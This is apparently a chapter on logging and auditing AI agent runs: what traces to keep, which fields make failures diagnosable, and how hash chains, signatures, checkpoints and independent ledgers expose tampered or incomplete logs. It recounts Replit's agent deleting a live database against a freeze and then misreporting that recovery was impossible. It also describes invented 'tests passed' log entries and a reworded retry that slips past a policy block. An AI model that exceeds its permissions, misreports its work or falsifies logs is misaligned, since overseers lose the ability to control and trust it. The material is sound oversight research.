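The 100-call run from the previous section has five million recorded tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, 100,000 such runs would take up 2 terabytes before compression, and a 5% sample would take up 100 gigabytes. Storing each message only once would reduce the full set to a fiftieth of its size, or 40 gigabytes, so the team could keep every run in less than half the space of the sample.

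If that is still too much, a team can keep the span of every tool call but store the bulky content for only some of them. AAIF recommends always storing the metadata but capturing raw content only for sampled runs, failures or debugging. But nobody has marked a silent failure as a failure, so its raw content will usually be missing.

Trimming results by size is safer where privacy rules allow it. An empty list takes up two bytes, so a rule that cuts only long results would preserve the evidence in the refund run. The log should also show which results were cut. When Claude Code captures content, it shortens long values to 60 kilobytes by default and records their original length, so a reader can tell which ones were shortened.

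Teams can also select runs by checking their outcomes, for example by searching the payment system for orders with two refunds. Suppose such checks catch 60% of silent failures and wrongly flag 1% of the other runs. Out of 100,000 runs, the team would keep about 1,030, of which 30 would be silent failures. That is one in 34, compared with one in 2,000 among all runs. The team would still need a small random sample, because the checks miss failures nobody thought to test for.

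Outcome checks often come late. A customer may report a missing refund weeks after the run, by which time a tail sampler has already kept or dropped the trace. OpenTelemetry mentions sending unsampled data to low-cost storage, which is probably the better default for agents. The team can keep everything there for a while and move a run to the searchable store if a check or complaint suggests it failed.

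### Measures to keep beside the traces

Traces are too detailed for watching thousands of runs at once, so operators use *metrics*, which are numbers measured over time, such as the share of a tool's calls that fail. Operators should calculate these over all runs, before any sampling, so that discarded traces are still counted.

*Repeated identical calls* are a sign that an agent is making no progress. In the IBM system, one model running behind a particular gateway used none of the tool results and kept issuing the same call until it reached the framework's step limit. This happened because of how the software there formatted the model's input. Engineers writing for CNCF, the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, recommend blocking identical consecutive calls as well as counting them, because a fast loop can use up a budget before anyone reads an alert.

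Tracking *cost per run* helps catch problems that develop more slowly, such as a context that keeps growing. The CNCF article recommends an alert when one session costs several times the agent's recent average. Unusually cheap runs are also worth checking, since a run that skips half its files costs less than one that opens them all.

The *empty-result rate* is the share of a tool's calls that return nothing. It works best for tools that rarely return nothing. If a search tool normally returns nothing 4% of the time, and hidden timeouts start to wipe out the results of 5% of its calls, the rate more than doubles to 8.8%. But most orders have no earlier refund, so a refund lookup might normally return nothing 90% of the time. The same fault would raise that rate only to 90.5%, which an operator could easily miss.

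These measures need to be calculated separately for each tool and agent. Siddharth and colleagues found that a router could score 82% accuracy on their 351 test requests by sending them all to one agent, because 289 of them belonged there. The overall figure would not show that the router had sent every other kind of request to the wrong agent.

Metrics systems make such breakdowns with *labels*, such as the tool's name. The run ID belongs on the spans instead, even though a run ID label would let an engineer go straight from an alert to the run. Prometheus, a widely used metrics system, stores a new time series for every unique combination of label values. Five agents, 20 tools and three possible results make at most 300 series. With run IDs added, 100,000 runs a day that each produce four combinations would create 400,000 new series daily, most of them with hardly any data. The CNCF engineers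 warn that this can crash the metrics server, and Grafana Labs' *Use bounded labels* lists session, request and trace IDs among the values never to use. With run IDs on the spans, an engineer who sees a tool's empty-result rate jump can search the trace store for that tool's calls in the same hour and open the runs behind them.

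## Which information a run record must hold

A run record must include the agent's earlier steps and tool calls, because the final answer is rarely enough to diagnose a failure. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from telemetry logs, reports that the final answer alone supported a complete diagnosis in 14 of 216 failed runs (6.5%). In the other 202, the earlier steps and tool calls revealed failures that the answer did not show.

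A verdict of "failed" gives little information about why a run failed. In *Debugging the Debuggers*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two engineers work out why 257 runs on coding, office and cloud-operations tasks had failed. In 83 runs, the largest group, the agent had not properly checked whether its work had the intended effect. In 47 it mishandled a failing tool, and in 42 it acted on the wrong target or left a workflow in the wrong state. When the agents tried again with only the evaluator's feedback, they solved 6 of the 257 tasks, compared with 56 when they had guidance drawn from a detailed record of the first attempt.

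### The fields

The table lists what a run log must contain to help find silent failures. The last column uses the refund run, in which a lookup timed out, the agent received an empty list, and the shop refunded order 1182 a second time.

| Field | Question it answers | In the refund run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact model input | What did the model have in front of it at this step? | An empty list, with no mention of a timeout |
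| Model output | What did the model request or claim? | A request to pay, then a message that the refund was on its way |
| Tool name | Which function did the harness run? | `lookup_refunds`, then `issue_refund` |
| Arguments | What did the function act on? | Order 1182, 240 euros |
| Full result | What came back? | `[]`, then "accepted" |
| Versions of model, prompt and tools | Which code and instructions were in use? | The wrapper that turns a timeout into an empty list |
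| Parent | Which operation started this one? | The refund agent's run |
| Data dependencies | Which earlier results did this step rely on? | The payment relied on the empty list |
| Retries | How many attempts did this call take? | One for each tool |
| Approvals | Who allowed this action, and with which arguments? | Nobody, because the shop requires no approval |
| State before and after | What did the action change? | One refund on the order before, two after |
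| Final check | Does the end result meet the task? | No: the shop has refunded 480 euros on a 240-euro order |

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 16 logging approaches in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that most keep inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer keep permissions or the model's reasoning. A logger can observe an input or a duration directly, but someone has to attach a permission to the action it covers. Some tools reconstruct missing reasoning from the inputs and outputs, but the result is a guess about the model and should be labeled as one.

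### Inputs and versions

A saved conversation can differ from what the model received, because the harness assembles a new input for every call and may drop old messages, summarize them or insert retrieved documents. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a format that lists the passages that entered the context, rather than the sources the agent could have searched. A harness that stores each message once can log the input to each call as an ordered list of message IDs.

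Version fields help engineers who have found one bad run find the others. Once they know that a particular version of the refund wrapper hides timeouts, they can search for every run that used that version and received an empty list. Without version fields, they have to guess from dates which runs used it.

Reproducing a run takes many more details. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) lists the model endpoint, prompt, tool definitions, parser, stopping rule and state of the environment. It also recommends recording the sampling settings the developer requested and those the software sent to the provider. For output that is identical down to the last bit, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists further details, including the exact bytes of the prompt, the hardware, the software libraries and the other requests that the server processed in the same batch. Even then, identical output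 is not certain. Customers of a hosted model usually can't see the hardware or the batch, so saving the outputs and replaying them is more realistic for most teams.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that saves the input, output, model version and sampling settings of each model or tool call. A developer can then replay a failed run from the saved outputs while running one repaired function live. In one of the six test incidents, a refund tool paid an amount taken from the order number. The replay failed with the old tool and passed with a version that capped the amount. Recording added 23 microseconds per call, though the test agents had only three steps and used simulated models.

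Such a replay is faithful only if each function's output depends only on its recorded input. This isn't true of functions that read a clock or a database, such as `lookup_refunds`. If an engineer calls it today for order 1182, it returns two refunds, and an agent that sees them would probably not pay. To reproduce the failure, the engineer needs a record of the state before the run and of the timeout.

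### Dependencies and approvals

A span tree doesn't record which results a step relied on. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through a run, describes graphs that record these dependencies. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes in between, the confirmation is wrong even though every step ran in the right order.

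GRADE labels each dependency between steps by the evidence for it. A dependency is *observed* if the trace shows both steps using the same resource, *declared* if extra logging recorded what the step read and wrote, and *inferred* if it rests on an assumption, for example that each step used everything before it. Even an observed dependency does not prove that one step relied on the other.

Zhao had to use different linking rules for different collections of runs. In one collection, the rule linked each step to the latest earlier step that had produced an identifier it used. That rule would miss the link in the refund run, because an empty list contains no identifier and the order number came from the customer. In another collection, the rule linked every database write to all earlier reads. This would catch the link, but it would also add many irrelevant ones in a longer run. A harness could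 avoid the problem by having the model name the results it relied on, although the model might name the wrong ones.

It is less clear whether dependencies help predict failure. Adding them to counts of steps and tool calls improved prediction in three of six collections. But when Zhao rewired the links at random, keeping the number of links per step the same, prediction was about as good. For now, the reason to record dependencies is that they help a person follow a run.

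An approval field also needs to record what the person approved, along with their name and the time. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the firm's policy requires a separate permission naming the recipient and the attachment, and none exists for that email. The click shows only that someone confirmed something under that account. For a refund, the approval should include the order and the amount, so that a reader can tell whether the person approved 24 euros or 240.

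### Five dimensions of an auditable run

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from an auditor who arrives after the run and has to reach a verdict. They argue that the verdict depends on five properties of the system and its records:

- *Action recoverability*: can the auditor establish what happened?
- *Lifecycle coverage*: does the record include the phases around each action, such as retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents?
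- *Policy checkability*: does the record settle whether the agent complied with a given rule?
- *Responsibility attribution*: can the auditor follow the chain from the tool that acted back to the person or agent that started the task?
- *Evidence integrity*: can the auditor trust that nobody has altered the record? Nian and colleagues grade this from no protection to digital signatures.

Lifecycle coverage, which includes recording blocked attempts and approvals, is easy to overlook because the final action may look normal. In one example, an agent queries customer records and sends an email. The log contains both actions but not the agent's first attempt, which a policy check blocked, or the human approval of a reworded second attempt. Without those records, an auditor cannot distinguish a routine email from a successful attempt to get around the policy.

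A phase may also be missing from the run record because it never happened. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem unsolved.

They propose two measures for action recoverability. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. *Record fidelity* is the average share of the necessary fields that the record holds for each action that does appear:

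- Action coverage rate = relevant actions in the record ÷ all relevant actions
- Record fidelity = average, over the recorded actions, of (necessary fields present ÷ necessary fields)

The refund run has two relevant actions, the lookup and the payment. Suppose the necessary fields for each are the tool name, time, arguments and result. With content capture off, both actions appear, so the coverage rate is 1, but each span holds only the name and time, two of the four necessary fields, so fidelity is 0.5. Turning on content capture raises fidelity to 1.

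The record does not show that the lookup failed, yet both measures are 1 because the list of necessary fields was too short. If the team adds "did the lookup complete?" as a fifth field for the lookup, that action scores 4/5 and the payment 4/4, and fidelity falls to 0.9. A high fidelity score is therefore reliable only if the list is complete. Nian and colleagues do not say what score is good enough, and they have not yet fully audited a deployed system with their framework.

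### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

In this framework, an agent can comply with a rule, violate it, or leave a record from which compliance is *undecidable*. Nian and colleagues prove a short proposition about the undecidable case.

An auditor can decide a rule only if the record holds every field the rule requires. These fields can come from different relevant steps, but if even one is missing from all of them, the rule is undecidable.

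The proof follows almost directly from the definition, and Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep. In practice, it means that logging more events doesn't help if every event lacks the same field.

Three possible rules for the refund agent show the effect. The last column assumes the team also records whether the lookup completed, what the order cost and how much the shop had already refunded.

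| Rule | Content capture off | Content capture on | With the extra fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up earlier refunds for the same order before paying | Undecidable | Complied | Complied |
| Pay only after a completed lookup has found no earlier refund | Undecidable | Undecidable | Violated |
| Never refund more than the order cost | Undecidable | Undecidable | Violated |

With content capture off, an auditor cannot check whether the agent followed even the first rule, because the spans don't show which order the agent looked up. Turning on capture makes that check possible, and the agent passes.

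The second rule still can't be evaluated because `[]` is ambiguous. If nine in ten orders have no earlier refund, about nine in ten runs have this ambiguity, and storing 100,000 runs instead of 100 doesn't resolve it. One true-or-false field, set inside the wrapper, would.

The proposition treats the required fields as fixed, which is slightly too strict. If the shop requires approval only for refunds above 500 euros, a checker can pass a 240-euro refund without an approval field. Teams can still use the result in advance by writing down their rules, listing the fields each one could need and comparing that list with what the harness records. This works for rules that a program can check. Nian and colleagues leave out rules that depend on the meaning of the text, such as "do not disclose anything that could identify the customer".

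*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* applies the same idea to claims about many actions. An incomplete record can reveal some silent failures, but it can't show that there were none. One email that clearly broke the policy contradicts the claim that a person approves every external email, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires a complete record for every external email. In the paper's constructed case, the permissions log for one hour disappeared in a storage migration, so no one can tell whether an email sent in that hour followed the policy.

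### Hiding fields from the same runs

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested how much missing fields matter. They generated 312 synthetic traces, 216 of which contained a fault, and asked five models whether each run had failed and where the failure began. They then showed the models the same runs with different fields hidden.

Each run has to update one particular ticket, document or order. In a faulty run, one component picks a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, a second component looks up that reference, and the system updates the wrong record without an error. A final checker then compares the result with the task and reports a mismatch. The *origin step* is the step where the wrong reference entered the run. The wrong update is a *symptom*, a later step where the failure becomes visible.

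With the full record, all five models detected nearly every failure, but their accuracy in naming the origin step varied widely:

| Model | Origin-step accuracy with the full record |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% |

Zhu and Pu also reduced each trace to fields that map directly onto the OpenTelemetry or OpenInference conventions. Detection barely changed. F1, which combines missed failures and false alarms, stayed at 99.5% or higher for every model. But origin-step accuracy fell to 0.5% or less, and about 99% of the answers named the symptom instead. An engineer who followed those answers would start repairing the update function, which had worked correctly.

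The experiment's design limits how far these numbers apply to real traces. Its final checker reports every failure, so a model can detect one by reading the last step. A silent failure such as the refund run has no such report, and there is no evidence that detection would be close to 99% there.

The reduced views also contain less than the two standards allow, because Zhu and Pu kept only a conservative set of general fields, the same for both. A real OpenTelemetry trace with message and tool-result recording turned on could include the model's choice of reference. The results therefore apply best to traces close to OpenTelemetry's defaults, and are weak evidence of what either format can hold.

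### Which fields mattered

To find out which information made the difference, Zhu and Pu sorted the fields into seven groups and removed them selectively. They ran this test on 216 of the traces, 144 of them faulty. The main groups were:

- *identity*: which component acted, and in what kind of step
- *decision*: which reference the component selected
- *provenance*: which record each reference stands for
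- *tool and state data*: inputs, arguments, results and changes to memory
- *checker evidence*: the expected and actual records

The other two groups covered the links between steps and the final status.

| Fields shown | Origin-step accuracy across the five models |
| --- | --- |
| All seven groups | 40.3% to 100% |
| All except decision | 0% |
| All except provenance | 9.0% to 66.0% |
| All except tool and state data | 81.2% to 100% |
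| Identity, decision, provenance and checker evidence | 86.1% to 100% |
| Decision, provenance and checker evidence | 5.6% to 61.8% |
| Tool and state data, checker evidence and final status | 0% |

When Zhu and Pu hid the tool and state data, Qwen 3.7 Max's accuracy rose from 40.3% to at least 81.2%. Details of later steps can apparently distract a weaker model from the origin of the failure. This is a reason to show a model only selected parts of a long record, but not to stop recording tool results, since the only visible clue in the refund run was a tool result.

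The 0% score without decision content partly reflects how Zhu and Pu built the test. The faulty runs come in pairs that share the same task, symptom and outcome but have different origins. The decision content is the only information that differs within a pair, so hiding it makes the two runs look identical. A model that gives the same answer for both can then be right about at most one. Guessing at random between the two origins would score 50%. The models scored 0% because nearly all of their answers named the later step where the system looked up the reference.

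The record of choices mattered most in this test, as expected when every fault is a bad choice of reference. A second test, in which a component accepted evidence it should have questioned, gave a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 92% of 25 faulty runs when it had the full record, and in none when the decision content was removed. In the refund run, however, the model's decision was reasonable, and the decisive missing field is whether the lookup completed. The most important field therefore depends on where faults enter the system.

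### Runs that look identical

Zhu and Pu used the same pairs to test whether models flag insufficient records. They hid enough fields to make the two inputs in each pair match byte for byte, and let the models answer "insufficient evidence". That is the only correct answer for these inputs, even when a guess happens to name the true origin.

When the input contained few fields, no model named a single origin. When it contained many, and so looked more complete, the models often did:

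| Model | Named an origin without sufficient evidence | After a prompt to rule out alternatives first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The stricter prompt also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more of the cases that did have sufficient evidence, 34.0% instead of 24.3%.

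Production traces can be ambiguous in the same way, like the empty list in the refund run. A model or a person who explained such a run confidently would be going beyond the evidence.

### What model inputs add

The traces in TelemetrySuffBench are synthetic, but *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs of three real agent systems on research, web and coding tasks. A proxy between each system and its model recorded every request and response, which required no changes to the agents.

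Three experts read the complete traces and marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. The decisive step can come later than the origin step. If a checking agent should have caught an earlier mistake and didn't, the experts blamed the checker.

Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-4o each trace and the correct answer to the task, and asked it to name the same agent and step. In some trials they removed the model inputs, the metadata or both. The metadata included the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

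| Record shown | Correct agent | Correct step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 62% | 28% |
| Without metadata | 55% | 21% |
| Without inputs | 54% | 18% |
| Without either | 51% | 16% |

Removing the inputs did more harm than removing the metadata, especially to identifying the step. An agent may ignore an important fact because it overlooked it or because it never received it. These failures need different repairs, but a developer can't tell them apart from the outputs alone. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failed runs from Who&When, an older collection that mostly lacks inputs. They judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of those runs.

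GPT-4o is an old model, so the losses are more informative than the absolute scores. The labels are also uncertain, because before discussing their disagreements, the experts agreed only moderately on the step, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

Zhu and Pu tested their five newer models on 218 of the same runs. The models named the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of runs with the full view, and in none with all content hidden. Their scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's, partly because Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of long model requests to keep each within 3,000 characters. This may have removed input the models needed to find the step.

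## Whether the record itself can be trusted

A run log can contain every field needed to diagnose a failure and still be wrong, because the program that wrote it may have left something out or recorded something that never happened. How far an entry can be trusted therefore depends on which program wrote it.

### Three authors of evidence

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, sort the evidence about a run by its author:

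- *The agent* writes messages about what it did. Dai and colleagues call these *narration*.
- *The harness* records tool calls and files their results.
- *An outside party*, such as a payment system or a mail server, keeps its own record of what reached it.

In the refund run, the agent wrote in its narration that the refund was on its way, and the harness logged an empty list. The failure is visible only in the payment system's records, which show two refunds for order 1182.

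An agent's account of its actions can mislead even when it admits a mistake. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback could not restore the data, which he disproved by recovering it himself. The agent also said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, but the only evidence of panic is the agent's own statement.

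### How a hash chain works

A harness's log is often an ordinary file or database table that anyone with write access can edit later. A *hash chain* makes such edits visible. A *hash* is a short value calculated from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find other data with the same hash.

The table shows three chained entries from the refund run. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 64 characters.

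| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Looked up refunds for order 1182; result `[]` | `0000` | `a81f` |
| 2 | Refunded 240 euros on order 1182; result "accepted" | `a81f` | `5c20` |
| 3 | Told the customer that the refund is on its way | `5c20` | `e7b4` |

The logging program builds the chain in three steps:

1. It hashes the content of entry 1 together with a fixed starting value, `0000`, and gets `a81f`.
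2. It hashes the content of entry 2 together with `a81f` and gets `5c20`.
3. It hashes the content of entry 3 together with `5c20` and gets `e7b4`.

An auditor verifies the log by recalculating each hash. Suppose someone has changed the amount in entry 2 to 24 euros. The auditor gets a different hash, say `19d3`, which doesn't match the stored `5c20`. If the forger has replaced the stored hash as well, entry 3 still contains `5c20` as the hash of the previous entry. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every hash from entry 2 to the end.

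Anyone who can write to the whole log can change an entry and quickly recompute the rest of the chain, because the method is public. The end of the chain is even easier to tamper with, since no later entry depends on it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain exposed the changes at nine positions but missed them at the last entry. A test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) also missed deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

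### Signatures and outside checkpoints

A *digital signature* stops most forgers from recalculating the chain. The logging program signs each entry with a private key, which a forger would need to produce a valid signature for a changed entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. But a harness that signs its own log holds the private key, so it can sign a false entry or a rewritten chain. Signatures also don't reveal that someone has removed the last few entries, because the remaining signatures are still valid.

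A *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash that another party keeps, closes these gaps for older entries. If the shop sends `e7b4` to a timestamping service after entry 3, it can no longer delete that entry or recalculate the chain unnoticed, because the altered log would not end in `e7b4`. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization service that keeps its log off the agent's machine and hashes entries so that operators can erase old content without breaking the chain. Even there, only an external checkpoint would expose an administrator who rewrote the entire table.

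Checkpoints also expose an operator who keeps two versions of a log, one for a customer and one for a regulator. Each version can have a valid chain, so checking the chains alone exposed none of the ten cases that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested, while comparing the logs with published checkpoints exposed all ten.

Entries written since the last checkpoint remain unprotected. Bindschaedler and colleagues make a checkpoint for every 100 events, so if the agent produces one event per second, an intruder can rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds. They combine the events' hashes in pairs and repeat this with the results until a single hash remains. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*, and only its final hash, the *root*, goes to the outside party. The operator can then prove that one event belongs to the batch by showing about seven hashes instead of all 100 events.

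Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the roots on a blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Most teams don't need this. The researchers consider write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and recommend a blockchain mainly for organizations that haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party to hold the checkpoints.

### Four grades of integrity

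Nian and colleagues include evidence integrity among their five dimensions of an auditable run, and they grade a log's protection from 0 to 3. The last column of the table lists the gaps in protection that remain at each grade.

| Grade | Protection | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: none | Nothing to check the log against | Any edit or deletion |
| 1: append-only | The system prevents deletion and reordering | No hash to reveal an edited entry |
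| 2: hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before | A recalculated chain, or a change at the end |
| 3: signed | A third party can check signatures without relying on the original system | False entries by the key holder, or a shortened log |

The scale has no separate grade for outside checkpoints, although a signed log without one can still lose its last entries unnoticed.

Added delay is a poor reason to stay at grade 0. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a system that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

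Most of those 8.3 milliseconds probably go to other work, including a network round trip and the policy check. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 0.1 milliseconds for a signature and less than 0.015 for adding an entry to a chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder takes about 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes per event.

### What a verified log leaves open

A valid chain with an outside checkpoint shows that nobody has changed the entries since the checkpoint, but not that they were true when the harness wrote them or that the harness recorded everything. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that a compromised logging program could suppress a real message and send the outside party the hash of a harmless substitute. The substitute would then pass every later check.

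Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log and then modified aider to write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, saying that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs.

Harnesses also leave events out of their logs without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent for coding, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects them all and prompts the model for one, but it saves neither the model's reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, tool calls were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs. Of the 412 calls the model sent, 37 (9%) were missing, nearly all because the model had sent several at once or used an argument that SWE-agent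 rejects.

Refused calls don't run, so these gaps probably hide few real actions. But they do hide what the model tried to do, and the log still looks complete. Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. Dai and colleagues found misleading entries or omissions in 33 of 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses, and nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

An audit of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had an append-only log, but the harness itself wrote it. The other thirteen had nothing of the kind. Language models made these judgments and had to quote the relevant code. A model from another vendor also found no framework that qualified, but no person rechecked this particular finding. The audit left out products without public source code, such as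 Claude Code.

### Readers rarely notice a false log

To test whether an experienced reader would notice an inconsistent log, Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on 14 tasks and gave the logs to three language models and a group of human volunteers. The readers also saw the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes, neither of which came from the harness.

With the logs, the models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. Detecting false entries in the logs was much harder. The researchers copied 115 logs and made one careful change to each copy: they removed a message, added one, or altered a detail, such as reporting a failing test as passing.

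| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was best at distinguishing altered logs from unaltered ones but still missed half of the alterations. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught more but also wrongly flagged two in five unaltered logs.

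Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked whether aider's log was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 answered no for 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply, but also for 5 of 13 faithful logs. It flagged all 14 logs with the invented sentence about passing tests. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence as the agent's own report every time. Someone investigating a failure usually asks what happened, so an invented success report could easily end up in the findings.

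The models also overestimated their evidence. Each had to quote passages to support its answers and say whether each passage rested on more than the agent's own words. The researchers found that 41% to 69% of the quotations did, but the models' own figures were 18 to 55 percentage points higher. Having a program label each passage with its author before anyone reads the log would be more reliable than asking the reader to keep track of who wrote what.

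Newer models may read logs more carefully, but if a log is consistent and only the harness wrote it, they, like any other reader, have nothing to compare it with.

### Why an agent's own log cannot clear it

Yue Zhao and colleagues argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a log written by the audited party can't show that an agent always followed a rule, however well the log is protected.

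Their example is a firm that says a person approves every external email. To turn this into a claim that an auditor can check, they first specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The resulting claim is that before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, a person had approved a permission naming that email's recipient and attachment. The relevant records are the agent's log, the authorization server's log of permissions and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

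For one email, all three records show the same recipient and attachment, so that email followed the policy. But the auditor then finds that the agent's log lists only three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account, even though the log is signed and hash-chained and passes verification. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Yue Zhao and colleagues leave that email undecided until another record shows who sent it.

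The general argument compares two possible versions of March:

1. In one version, the agent sends emails A and B, both with permission, and its log lists both. The firm's claim is true.
2. In the other, the agent also sends email C without permission, and its log omits C. The claim is false.
3. The agent's log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both.
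4. "Supported" would be wrong if C was sent, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it wasn't. The only safe verdict is "undecidable".

Signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because the signed entries are also identical. The mail gateway's log does differ, because only one version contains C. Financial auditors look for missing transactions the same way. They start from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, and check whether each item appears in the company's books.

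The argument assumes that the audited party could have omitted an entry. The conclusion wouldn't apply to a firm that could prove its harness records every action, but SWE-agent's missing calls show that this needs proof even when nobody intends to deceive. The argument also assumes that the outside writer is accurate. The mail gateway's log can support the firm's claim only if every external email passes through the gateway. If the agent can send mail by another route, the gateway's log can miss emails, just as the agent's can. Yue Zhao and colleagues constructed the email case for teaching and have not tested their method on a deployed agent.

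### Comparing two records

A *second writer* is a component outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. Dai and colleagues built one for their test runs and called its record the *ledger*. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and the test environment logged every process the agent started and every file it changed.

A program then compared the ledger with the harness's log. It treated anything found only in the ledger as an omission from the log, and anything found only in the log as an invention or an alteration. The program needed 15 to 26 lines of code for each log format, plus a list of exceptions for text that the harness legitimately adds.

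In the 28 aider runs with false logs, the comparison found every omission and every invented sentence. For a stricter test, Dai and colleagues set their rules before running three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered ones. It also correctly reported that 15 of SWE-agent's unaltered logs were missing tool calls.

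When the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different task's run, the program flagged all 199, so the rules weren't simply too lenient to raise an alarm.

Getting the exceptions right takes some work, however. In an earlier test, the comparison detected 109 of 115 altered logs. But with only the exceptions chosen in advance, it would also have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals, mostly because harnesses don't send a run's last tool result back to the model. A team applying the method to a new harness is likely to see similar false alarms at first.

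The researchers also had a language model that knew all the rules try to add false entries without being detected. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded, because the program checked only whether a sentence existed in the ledger. A one-line change stopped these repeats in a second round of 50 attempts, but it also flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from one harness.

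A program has to compare the ledger with the log. When Dai and colleagues simply gave the models both, the share of faults the models named in the main runs changed by two percentage points or less.

### When the model receives the false result too

A record of model traffic does not help if a tool's result is falsified before the model sees it. In 14 further runs, Dai and colleagues intercepted the test output and changed any failing result to a pass. The model received the false result, and the log and the proxy both recorded it. The process log, however, contained the test program's *exit code*, the number a program returns to indicate whether it succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

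The wrapper in the refund run accidentally hides the timeout by returning an empty list, so a proxy on the model's side of the wrapper would record only that list. Capturing the timeout requires a second logger on the other side.

### Where a second writer can sit

The main options see different parts of a run:

| Position | What it records | What it misses | In the refund run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
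| Model gateway | Requests to the model and its replies | Whether tool results are true; model calls by another route | The same empty list |
| Tool gateway | Calls, arguments, results and approvals | Actions through a shell or direct connection | The timeout, if it sits between the wrapper and the payment system |
| Operating system | Processes, file changes and exit codes | What an action means; work on other machines | Perhaps a connection with no reply |
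| Affected service | Changes it made | Requests that never reached it | Two refunds for one order |

Keeping the record at the affected service often takes the least extra work because the service already keeps records. A payment system has to record which refunds it paid, and a mail gateway usually logs what it delivers. The other positions need extra software. Dai and colleagues' proxy added about one millisecond to each model call. Their ledger needed only slightly more space than the logs it checked, but their implementation used 2.8 times as much because some harnesses rewrite their whole log file at every step.

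*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a larger system, about 4,300 lines of code, for agents on supercomputers. A probe in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, observes the requests that programs make to the kernel, and a separate verifier keeps the ledger. Because the probe is in the kernel, it suits agents that write and run their own scripts.

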